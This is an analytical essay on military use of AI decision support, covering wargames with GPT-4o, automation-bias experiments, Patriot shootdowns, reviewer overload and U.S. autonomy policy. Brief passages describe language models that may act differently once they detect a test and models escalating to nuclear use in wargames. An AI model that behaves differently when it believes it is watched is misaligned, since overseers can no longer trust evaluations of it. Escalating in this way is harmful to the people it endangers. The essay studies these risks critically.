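*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises from July 2025 in which American officers used AI as a staff assistant. The assistant was Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

In an exercise about the Pacific, one team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked reasonable but needed more resources than the team had. The players realised this about 30 minutes into the game, but one of them still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

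In the other exercise, students had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The exercise's lead facilitator noticed that neither the students nor Donovan had addressed what the crisis might mean for Taiwan, which the written scenario didn't mention.

Wilcox and Metcalf argue that this shows language models are fundamentally unable to reason about situations without precedent. The example is too weak to support that conclusion, because the students missed Taiwan as well. The facilitator seems to have spotted the problem by remembering that earlier classes used to discuss Taiwan, which suggests that experience helped more than imagination. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the best models of late 2026 do well at unfamiliar games such as those in ARC-AGI-3. The evidence, which Wilcox and Metcalf themselves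 call anecdotal, is more persuasive as a warning that a bad first plan can shape everything a staff does afterwards.

### How much a wargame can show

None of the players in these games, human or machine, had anything real to lose. Payne suggests that fear helped Kennedy and Khrushchev avoid war in 1962, and that a model may lack anything like it. Human players in a seminar room don't feel that fear either. League and Dawson add that games give players a strong bias towards action that doesn't match reality.

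A model may also behave differently if it detects signs that it is in a test. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences, and never mentioned a simulation. But the countries had names like Red and Purple, from which a capable model could easily infer that the scenario was a game. If it did, its choices would be weak evidence of what it would do in a real war.

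The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. A model that had practised on thousands of simulated wars might treat a real war as another exercise and discount any evidence that it was real.

Defenders of the models can reply that people escalate too. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, 65 per cent of the expert teams that had de-escalated on the first move became aggressive on the second, after the misfire. The figure was 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the difference between people and GPT-4 could be due to chance. Payne also points out that the world has had nuclear weapons for only 80 years, so human restraint may be partly luck.

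Other evidence favours people. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier wargames in which human players were more cautious than the models in their own study. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on American wargames of the 1950s, in which replacing people with computer models led to more use of nuclear weapons. The strongest reason for caution is that small changes in the instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. An army could test a model in 1,000 simulated crises and still not know how it would respond to orders worded differently.

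Researchers could narrow the uncertainty by giving the same crisis to human teams and to several models, and running it hundreds of times with and without an explicit objective, a deadline and a score that counts dead civilians. League and Dawson call for a programme of this kind. It would show which instructions make a model dangerous, although it couldn't reproduce the stakes of a real war.

Armed forces can already use these models safely to play commanders in training. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes how the US Army's Command and General Staff College had a language model act as the headquarters above the students in a large exercise. A foolish order from the model would waste an afternoon of the students' time, but it would give them useful practice in questioning such orders. A model that escalates too readily could also make a good opponent, because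 real enemies are sometimes reckless.

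## Officers approving a machine's advice

Armed forces that use AI in combat usually promise that a person will approve whatever the machine proposes. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Approval catches some mistakes, but how many depends on what the person can see, how much time they have, and whether they still expect the machine to be wrong sometimes.

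### Choosing, approving and vetoing

Suppose the brigade at the bridge has software that finds targets for its artillery. An officer who chooses a target sees the possible targets with the evidence for each, and can ask for others. Choosing takes the most time because the officer has to compare them.

An officer who only approves the software's proposals gets one at a time, such as firing on an orchard, and the guns don't fire until the officer agrees. To do better than guess, the officer needs evidence the software hasn't interpreted, such as drone video, and a few minutes to study it.

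An officer with a veto might have 30 seconds to stop guns that will otherwise fire. That is enough time only for someone who is already watching, knows what else is in the area and can quickly tell that something is wrong. If the officer is on the telephone, the guns fire. In automatic mode, Patriot crews have only this kind of veto.

A commander can go from choosing targets to approving the software's choices without noticing. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one, with software that removes options before the commander sees them. If the software finds 40 possible targets and displays three, it has rejected 37 before the commander chooses. Teaching commanders to be sceptical of recommendations won't help with targets they never see. They would need to check a sample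 of the rejected targets from time to time.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice on a simple military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds and then ten more. In most of the later rounds, they received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

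People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But changing an answer was often right, so these figures measure how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them.

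In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistakes more directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice in these rounds was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent.

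Kahn and colleagues also report a rate of rejecting correct advice that is probably much too high. They put it at about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups, which would mean serious under-trust. The figure is based on 516 cadet rounds, almost as many as the roughly 519 easier rounds the cadets did with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it, which is agreement with the AI, not distrust.

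Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point cadets were harder to mislead because they are all taught about AI, though they say they can't prove it. Their analysis gives the idea only limited support. Cadets still resisted wrong advice better than the public did after the analysis adjusted for age, sex and skill at the task, but people who knew more about AI were not significantly better at resisting it. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and may have tried harder because the task was close to their future work.

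### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a much more realistic tool in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system that a military uses for targeting. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to accept it. The aversion was especially strong when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the paper's abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

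This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever the machine recommends. Most people would also want a reviewer to be more cautious when civilians may die. But an experiment can't easily reproduce the pressure in a headquarters whose commander wants hundreds of targets by morning.

Senior American officers seem to be selective as well. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems, on a scale he converted to run from 0 to 1. They gave the most precise systems an average of 0.70 and moderately precise ones 0.59, and they preferred systems under some human control. These ratings show what officers say they would trust, but they may behave differently at the end of a night shift.

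### What Hawley learned from Patriot crews

Participants in an experiment judge only a few cases, whereas a Patriot crew may watch a screen for weeks before anything happens. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as a US Army psychologist. He warned the army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

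Hawley argues that people are very bad at supervising automated weapons. A crew member who has only been monitoring has a poor grasp of the wider situation and needs time to catch up, but an incoming missile leaves too little time for that. The Patriot crews of 2003 also trusted the system too much because the army had taught them to. After the 1991 war, the army cut their training and put less experienced people in the control stations, and it tested crews on rote drills. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

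The army changed its training after 2003. It accepted that Patriot can be wrong, had crews practise on incidents like the two shootdowns, and taught them to question the system's identification of a target. But it didn't make the courses much longer, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. When Hawley wrote in 2017, crews were still making similar mistakes in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. The new training seems to have helped crews much more with mistakes the army already knew about than with unfamiliar ones.

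Hawley's evidence comes from investigations and long observation, so it can't show how much each cause contributed. It is more convincing because he warned of the problem in 1992, before it killed anyone.

The Patriot crews trusted their machine too much and the Israeli participants trusted theirs too little, perhaps because they feared different mistakes. A crew that wrongly ignores a missile may die within a minute, while an officer who wrongly rejects a building as a target can usually look at it again the next day. If so, people will over-trust a machine most when rejecting its advice puts them in danger.

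### The supervision paradox

Making a machine more reliable can make it harder to supervise. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People who hardly ever see a mistake stop looking for one and lose the skills they need to take over. Kahn and colleagues quote a research review that similarly found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

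If a machine gets 2 per cent of its proposals wrong and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of those errors, 0.4 per cent of all proposals are uncaught errors. If engineers then halve the machine's error rate to 1 per cent, but the reviewer pays less attention as a result and catches only 40 per cent of the errors, the uncaught share rises to 0.6 per cent.

Armies should still buy reliable machines, because if the error rate fell to 0.1 per cent, even a reviewer who caught nothing would let through fewer errors than before. The risk is highest with machines that are good enough to make people inattentive but not good enough to work without them, which Hawley calls the "dangerous middle ground".

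A machine's error rate can also jump above its rate in peacetime tests when the enemy does something new. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 proposals, a reviewer who checks 20 a day will get a wrong one about every 50 days. If the rate rises to one in ten, the reviewer will get about two a day and will be out of practice at spotting them.

The experiments with aircraft pictures provide little evidence about this problem, because the AI's advice was wrong about half the time and anyone who checked it in the easier rounds would soon have found a reason to be suspicious. In a more realistic test, officers would use a tool for weeks and receive wrong advice only once or twice. Armed forces could do something similar in exercises by adding known errors to the list of proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. Hawley warns that simulators have trouble recreating extreme situations,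 so reviewers who catch planted errors might still miss real ones.

Plans are harder to check than identifications. Pfaff notes that an operator can, at least in principle, find out whether a vehicle was a tank, but no one can verify a forecast of the enemy's intentions in advance. Even afterwards, a plan that failed may have been the best one available. An officer who approves a plan is therefore mostly judging its assumptions, so the software needs to list them.

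### One reviewer and 1,000 proposals

Faster software gives each reviewer more to check. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven software so that 20 people could do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003, so each person was responsible for about 100 times as much of the output.

In an example with invented figures, a reviewer who works eight hours a day and needs eight minutes to check a proposal properly can check 60 a day. One proposal in 100 is wrong, and a proper check catches 80 per cent of the errors. The reviewer approves any proposals beyond those 60 almost without looking, and catches 10 per cent of the errors in them.

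| Proposals a day | Average time available for each | Number checked properly | Uncaught errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6 minutes | 50 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 2.4 minutes | 60 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 29 seconds | 60 | 8.6 |

The list is now 20 times as long, but 86 times as many errors go uncaught. This is true even though the software is as accurate as before and the reviewer is working just as hard.

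Checking all 1,000 proposals properly would take 133 hours, a day's work for 17 reviewers. A headquarters with only one reviewer can limit itself to the 60 proposals that person can check in a day. If it approves the rest unchecked, it has in practice automated most of the decisions, even though a person's name is on every one.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not require a person to approve every shot. Some human-supervised defensive weapons, such as those protecting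 a ship from a sudden attack, don't need the senior review.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The gap exists because the directive classifies weapons by whether an operator selected the target. If an officer approves coordinates and a missile flies to them, the officer has selected the target, even if software proposed it and the officer spent five seconds on it. The missiles that hit the school at Minab were no more autonomous than a missile that flies to approved coordinates.

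The laws of war and the military's targeting procedures still apply to such strikes, as supporters of the present policy can point out, but these rules mostly concern whether a strike is lawful. They give much less guidance on how to test the software behind it or how much time a reviewer should have.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. The Pentagon would then have to name one person accountable for each engagement, have people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, keep readable records of the AI's reasoning, and legally review the software itself. These proposals are sensible, but nobody can carefully review a target in 29 seconds. A daily limit on how many targets one person may approve would make the rule much stronger, and inspectors could easily check it.

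Under section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, a Pentagon team will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and this framework could cover the models inside decision-support systems. The assessments would be most useful if they included officers working with the software at a realistic pace, because a model's accuracy alone doesn't show how many of its errors a reviewer will catch.

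### Showing sources, flagging unfamiliar cases and allowing delay

Defenders of human review reply that people catch errors when the system is designed to help them. The design feature with the best evidence is showing people the original information. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battles, with or without help from software that analysed images. In simple situations, where people were confident in what they could see, the software did not significantly change their choices.

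Explanations written by the software do not always help reviewers. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanatory features made people less averse to the AI, which helps only if they accept more good advice without also accepting more bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that the best designs get people to check the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A reviewer is better off with the satellite image and its date than with the software's paragraph on why the building is probably a barracks.

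Reviewers should also see the case against a proposal. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, and then had to decide how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 changed their answer. The robot was as persuasive as the human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, and 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. The study had no group that reconsidered the question without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. But the result suggests that an officer's approval can depend on which argument came last, and Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values together.

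The evidence that warnings help is more indirect. Kahn and colleagues told participants either that an adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time in the first case and 4.6 per cent in the second, while the public responded almost the same way in both. So people with some training may well heed a warning. But this warning described the adviser in general, whereas a system that flags unfamiliar cases has to recognise each one. The Patriot software would probably not have flagged the British Tornado, because the aircraft fitted a stored pattern.

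Even imperfect flags would help an overloaded reviewer decide where to look. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 proposals, flags put seven of the day's ten errors among the 60 proposals that the reviewer checks properly. Uncaught errors would fall from 8.6 a day to 4.1, which is still 41 times as many as with a list of 50.

The evidence on delay is the most mixed. In 1983 Petrov could be sure of his judgement only after waiting. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the time limit may not have been the reason.

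Hawley describes how an attempt to delay Patriot launches failed. After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. Interference then caused a radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He didn't know, or had forgotten, that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor hit the US Navy F/A-18. Switching the battery to semi-automatic mode as well would have given the officer the delay he thought he had, because readying a launcher would not have fired it.

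## Proposed tests for which decisions to automate

The Patriot crews of 2003 tried to add a safeguard to a system already in the field. Several researchers have proposed deciding earlier which tasks to give a machine, based on features of the task that a staff can see before anything goes wrong. Their tests give the same answer for easy cases, such as balancing an aircraft's cargo, but differ on what makes other cases hard.

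### Cummings's ranking by uncertainty

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, Cummings (2017) ranks tasks by the kind of reasoning they need, extending a scheme that the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Cummings is a former US Navy fighter pilot, and many of her examples come from flying.

Skill-based tasks are the easiest to automate. To keep an aircraft steady, a pilot reads the gauges and adjusts the controls within seconds, and a computer can do the same with equations if its sensors work. Rule-based tasks are the next easiest. When a fire light comes on, the pilot steadies the aircraft and then looks up the procedure in the manual, and a computer can store that procedure.

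People need knowledge-based reasoning when no procedure quite fits. In 2009 birds disabled both engines of an airliner leaving New York. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had to work out quickly whether the plane could reach a runway, and chose to land on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. Expertise is at the top of the ranking. It lets an experienced person size up a very uncertain situation and act without comparing every option, as Klein's fire commanders did.

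Uncertainty rises at each level, and Cummings argues that people handle high uncertainty better than computers do. How hard a task is to automate therefore depends on where it is done. A drone can navigate fairly easily because the sky is nearly empty, while a driverless car has to predict what every nearby cyclist will do. For weapons, her key question is whether the system can "resolve ambiguity in order to achieve acceptable outcomes". A missile can hit a fixed installation, but in 2017 she judged that no drone could establish from live images that it had found a particular person and that a strike would kill nobody else.

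The ranking is a good guide to brittleness but a poor guide to unreliability. At Dhahran, a rounding error made the Patriot fail at a skill-level task, predicting where a missile would be a moment later. A task can also move up a level without anyone noticing. Identifying the British Tornado looked like a rule-level task because the aircraft fitted the pattern and gave no IFF reply, but the crew needed to ask what else could explain those two facts.

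### Goldfarb and Lindsay's table

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) draw on economics to divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether the guns in the orchard are real. Judgment means deciding what each outcome is worth, such as how much danger to the nearby town is acceptable to silence the guns. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes judgment more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

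Sometimes a commander can make the judgment in advance. "Intercept any ballistic missile heading for the base" is a single judgment that a machine can apply thousands of times. A rule for shelling orchards near towns would have to cover school hours, refugees, the value of the guns and much else, so someone has to judge each case. Goldfarb and Lindsay combine this difference with the supply of data:

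| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

An old story, which *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* calls apocryphal, illustrates why plentiful data is not enough for planning. Officials fed a computer their data on the Vietnam War, asked when they would win, and returned after the weekend to find a card saying they had won in 1965.

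The most useful part of the table is the warning about clear goals and sparse data, because a machine given both will efficiently pursue the wrong target. But a large database can make sparse data hard to notice. The American target database had many entries, and the rule that a naval base is a lawful target was clear, so a staff could easily have put strikes like the one on Minab under "automation advantage". But the database lacked current information about one building. Goldfarb and Lindsay do say that the quality of data matters as well as the quantity, and that data can stop being relevant when the surroundings or the mission change. A staff using their table should therefore ask how good the data are for each case.

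### CSET's questions about a particular system

In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed three questions to ask about a particular decision-support system and its users. These questions matter even more for a system that acts without approval.

The first test is whether the system's scope is well defined and understood, including whether it forecasts physical events, such as the path of a shell, or human behaviour. The second is whether the training data support the system's conclusions, since combat data are scarce and the enemy distorts them. The third is how well the people and the machine perform as a team, including whether an organisation relies on the software mainly because it is easy to use.

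These questions would have exposed several of the problems behind the Tornado's loss, but they come with no standard for which answers are good enough. A battery commander might answer "partly" to all three and still not know whether to switch on the automatic mode. CSET's recommendations help a little, because they call for commanders to set the time, place and context in which a system may be used and to change its settings as conditions change. CSET also recommends that units recertify regularly and record AI failures much as they record other mishaps.

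Pfaff (2026) proposes in *Fighting with Data* that people and machines be judged together by how well they fit their surroundings. Representational fit is whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand, inferential fit is whether it helps people form plausible explanations, and adaptive fit is whether decisions improve with feedback. Only measuring adaptive fit would reveal that a system had fallen behind the enemy in the months since it passed its tests.

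### Matching an enemy's speed

All these tests tend to treat leaving a decision to people as the cautious choice. Supporters of wider automation reply that human delay can be the greater danger. Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* reports that David Kumashiro, a US Air Force brigadier general, asked how people could understand and react to "thousands of kill chains" at once. A kill chain is the whole process from detecting a target to destroying it. If Russia or China released thousands of automated weapons together, a staff that reviewed each one might lose the battle before finishing the review.

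War on the Rocks extends the argument to senior headquarters, arguing that advanced AI should also shape operational and strategic decisions, even though humans may often be unable to understand its most decisive recommendations.

Speeding up one part of an army also puts pressure on the rest. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that faster targeting will quickly exhaust artillery units' ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. They also want AI to shorten the 72 hours that American staffs take to plan a day's air sorties. They see data as the main obstacle in both cases, because much of it sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

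The supporters also question how well people perform. At the conference Breaking Defense covered, US Army Brigadier General Ross Coffman said that people scanning through a gunsight pick up only 80 to 85 per cent of what they should.

The speed argument is convincing when an enemy weapon limits the time to decide. If drones will arrive in 40 seconds, a defence that takes two minutes is useless. But those drones do not shorten the time available to decide whether to invade next week. The argument can also be used to excuse weak testing. Ryan Close, who worked on air systems at an army laboratory, told the same conference that the army might have to relax some testing and safety guidelines to keep up with less scrupulous enemies. With less testing, the army would not know the error rate of its fast system.

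### Why Johnson thinks speed is the wrong aim

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that enthusiasts for speed have misread Boyd. The most important stage of the loop is orientation, in which people use their experience, culture and new information to make sense of what they see. A staff that has misunderstood the enemy will only make its mistakes sooner if it speeds up. Johnson adds that machines excel at games with fixed rules, but an enemy in war tries to change the rules.

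Johnson also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are especially hard to contain in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly causes others. Unlike a university, linked algorithms that react to each other within seconds have almost no slack in which to recover from a mistake.

Mission command is another way to speed up decisions, because junior commanders who know the aim don't have to wait for new orders. This could save hours, but it won't help a crew that has only seconds to stop a missile.

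Kumashiro answers that a commander could put part of his or her intent into software and adjust the settings of everyone's AI advisers. Johnson replies that an algorithm cannot encode everything people care about, such as mercy, and that its designers cannot prepare it for every situation. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* also warns that if commanders at every level rely on AI, an army that believes in decentralised command may end up centralising command in an imperfect model.

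Johnson's broadest claim is that restricting AI to low-level decisions will not contain its effects, because a small tactical act can have strategic consequences. People's acts can too, as happened with the *Vincennes*, so any decision that could have such consequences calls for care, whether a person or a machine makes it.

### Matching and explaining

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We’ll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* that machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases, while war demands abduction, which looks for the best explanation of what one sees.

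For example, the guns in the orchard have been silent for two nights. In 18 of the last 20 such cases the guns had moved, so by induction these have probably moved too. An officer using abduction would look for the best explanation of all the evidence, including the silence and the lack of fresh tracks on the only road out. That explanation may be that the gunners are waiting for the column to reach the bridge, even if this enemy has never done that before. Matching, as defined at the start, is a very simple form of induction. Hunter and Bowen conclude that neither more data nor more computing power can overcome AI's limits in command.

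Hidden information adds to the difficulty. According to *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information*, choosing well in chess is conceptually simple, since the right move is the one that leads to the best position. In military conflict, the value of a choice also depends on how the players have behaved and would have behaved in other circumstances. Silence from the orchard reveals little if the enemy would also keep its guns silent when they are staying put.

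Pfaff replies that AI is particularly good at supporting abduction. In Pfaff's example, a model detects that some armoured vehicles are oddly scattered. Soldiers suggest that the formation is a feint or protecting something valuable, and the model searches for radio signals and supply traffic that would support either explanation. But the soldiers supply the explanations, so Hunter and Bowen could accept the example without changing their minds.

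A better reply is that how a system learned does not determine what it can do. People learn from examples too. A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game by experiment, as the leading models did on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, is forming and testing explanations. Hunter and Bowen were writing about "narrow" AI and described general AI as existing only in science fiction. Their claim that more computing power could not help now looks wrong, although their warning still applies to systems that mainly match patterns, such as Patriot.

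### How many unfamiliar cases are too many

Much of the disagreement comes down to how often unfamiliar cases occur and how much delay costs. A simple comparison with invented figures shows how the two interact. The machine gets 1 per cent of familiar cases wrong and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while people get 5 per cent of all cases wrong. If *u* is the share of cases that are unfamiliar, the machine's error rate is

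0.01 × (1 − *u*) + 0.60 × *u* = 0.01 + 0.59*u*

The machine's overall error rate equals the human rate of 0.05 when *u*, the share of unfamiliar cases, is 0.04 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.07. Automation therefore makes fewer errors than people only if fewer than about 7 per cent of cases are unfamiliar, even though the machine's error rate on familiar cases is one-fifth of the human rate.

Suppose every decision has to wait for a person, and each wait does 20 per cent as much harm as an error. Over 100 decisions, people make five errors and the delays do as much harm as another 20. The total harm is equivalent to 0.25 errors per decision, and the limit rises to 0.24 ÷ 0.59, or about 41 per cent.

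The table gives the limit for several levels of harm from delay, and for a better machine that gets 20 per cent of unfamiliar cases wrong.

| Cost of delay, as a share of the cost of an error | Limit if the machine errs on 60% of unfamiliar cases | Limit if it errs on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 21% |
| 5% | 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 41% | No limit |

A delay penalty of 20 per cent is very high, since it makes five short waits as bad as one wrong decision. It may be realistic when missiles are in the air. For a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow, the penalty is usually close to zero, so the lower limits apply.

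The example probably overstates human accuracy by assuming that people handle unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. If they got 4 per cent of familiar cases and 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones wrong, the limit for the original machine would rise only from 7 to 9 per cent if delay did no harm. The calculation also gives all errors equal weight, so the limit should be much lower for a machine whose rare mistakes are catastrophic.

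### Handing unfamiliar cases to people

An army doesn't have to give the machine every case or none. With 10 per cent of cases unfamiliar and no delay cost, the original machine gets 6.9 per cent wrong, which is worse than people. But it could recognise nine in ten of the unfamiliar cases and refer them to people. In 1,000 decisions:

- The machine decides 900 familiar cases and gets 9 wrong.
- It fails to refer 10 unfamiliar cases and gets 6 of them wrong.
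- People decide the other 90 and get 4.5 wrong on average.

The total is 19.5 errors, or about 2 per cent, compared with 50 if people decided everything. People also consider only 90 cases instead of 1,000, so they can spend about 11 times as long on each.

The machine doesn't need to be very good at recognising unfamiliar cases for this to help, because referring just over a third of them would make the combination as accurate as people alone. If the machine also unnecessarily referred one in ten familiar cases, the error rate would rise to only about 2.3 per cent, but people would have twice as many cases to decide.

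The difficult part is getting a machine to detect the cases it cannot judge reliably. Coffman wanted any information from a machine to come with a "confidence factor". But a machine can assign high confidence to a false match, as the Soviet warning computer did in 1983. A check based on different evidence, such as a second kind of sensor, is safer. Referring a case to a person also takes time, and in the last seconds of a missile's flight there is too little left to do so.

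### What an enemy will do about it

An enemy has a strong incentive to raise the share of unfamiliar cases. In the example, a familiar attack fools the machine once in 100 attempts, while an unfamiliar one fools it 60 times in 100. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that a savvy adversary "will attempt to change the problem".

If the enemy raised the unfamiliar share from 10 to 40 per cent, the machine alone would get about 25 per cent of cases wrong. Referring nine in ten of the unfamiliar cases to people would keep the error rate just under 5 per cent, but people would have to decide 360 of every 1,000 cases instead of 90. A clever enemy would also choose unfamiliar attacks that look familiar. If the machine then detected only half of the unfamiliar cases, the error rate would be almost 14 per cent.

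The new attack can be simple. Hunter and Bowen cite Goldfarb and Lindsay on AlphaDogfight, an American contest between AI pilots in simulated air combat, where the AI had become so used to complex opponents that a simpler threat fooled it.

A new tactic takes effort to invent and stops working once the other side adapts. A new decoy that fools a targeting program might work for a year if the army using the program updates it annually, but for only a week if that army can update it in days. This supports Pfaff's view that adapting faster than the enemy matters more than deciding faster.

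Peacetime tests will usually make a system look too good. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) expects AI weapons to share the faults of driverless cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and failures that stay hidden until the wrong moment. She warns that relying only on simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights, and wants governments to build physical test ranges. An army could also get a more realistic error rate by giving a team of officers a few weeks to try to fool the system, with a prize if they succeed.

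### What newer models have changed

Some technical claims in these proposals are out of date. In 2017 Cummings cited a program that identified objects in pictures with 15.8 per cent accuracy among about 22,000 categories, and others that reached 60 to 70 per cent among 1,000. By 2021 the best programs exceeded 90 per cent on the standard test with 1,000 categories. Cummings also wrote that knowledge-based reasoning was beyond computers for the moment, and that algorithms could consider only variables their designers had identified early on. Current language models do not fit that description, and the best ones solve many problems for which nobody wrote a procedure.

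Parts of Johnson's 2022 article are also dated. Johnson wrote that AI could not effectively or reliably complement people in judging a strategic environment, and that operational planning needed great care even when people and machines worked together. In the Air Force's planning trials, software helped crews with some of the planning, though the trials did not test strategic judgment.

In the example, cutting the machine's error rate on unfamiliar cases from 60 to 20 per cent triples the limit when delay does no harm. That would justify automating more decisions, but an army would still need to know how often unfamiliar cases occur.

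Language models also do not follow the order of Cummings's ranking, in which following rules is easier to automate than reasoning without them. *Assured autonomy* (2025) explains that a language model produces the most plausible continuation of its instructions. This works well for drafting and brainstorming but is a liability for enforcing safety rules that allow no exceptions. Such a model might suggest a clever river crossing and then plan artillery fire on the town the brigade has orders to spare. A rule-based check, like the one for infrared weapons in cloudy weather, could reject such a plan.

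Better reasoning does not supply missing facts. A drone's camera cannot see who is inside a house, so even a very capable model may not know whether a strike would kill bystanders. Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgment also still applies to more capable models. A model may predict what shelling the orchard would do to the town, but someone with authority still has to decide how much harm to accept. The wargames in which a stated objective led models to use nuclear weapons suggest that this decision matters more as models become more capable.

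Cummings has become stricter. In 2017 she thought any ban on autonomous weapons would need a carefully defined scope. Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls for a ban on using generative AI, which includes language models, to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon. The ban would last until researchers can model and predict hallucinations, the false outputs that such systems present as fact. Researchers would therefore have to know when a model will be wrong, not just lower its average error rate. That is a sensible requirement for weapons, since handing difficult cases to people works only if something can recognise those cases. The ban would still let a headquarters use language models for translation, back-office work and brainstorming, which Cummings counts among their benefits.
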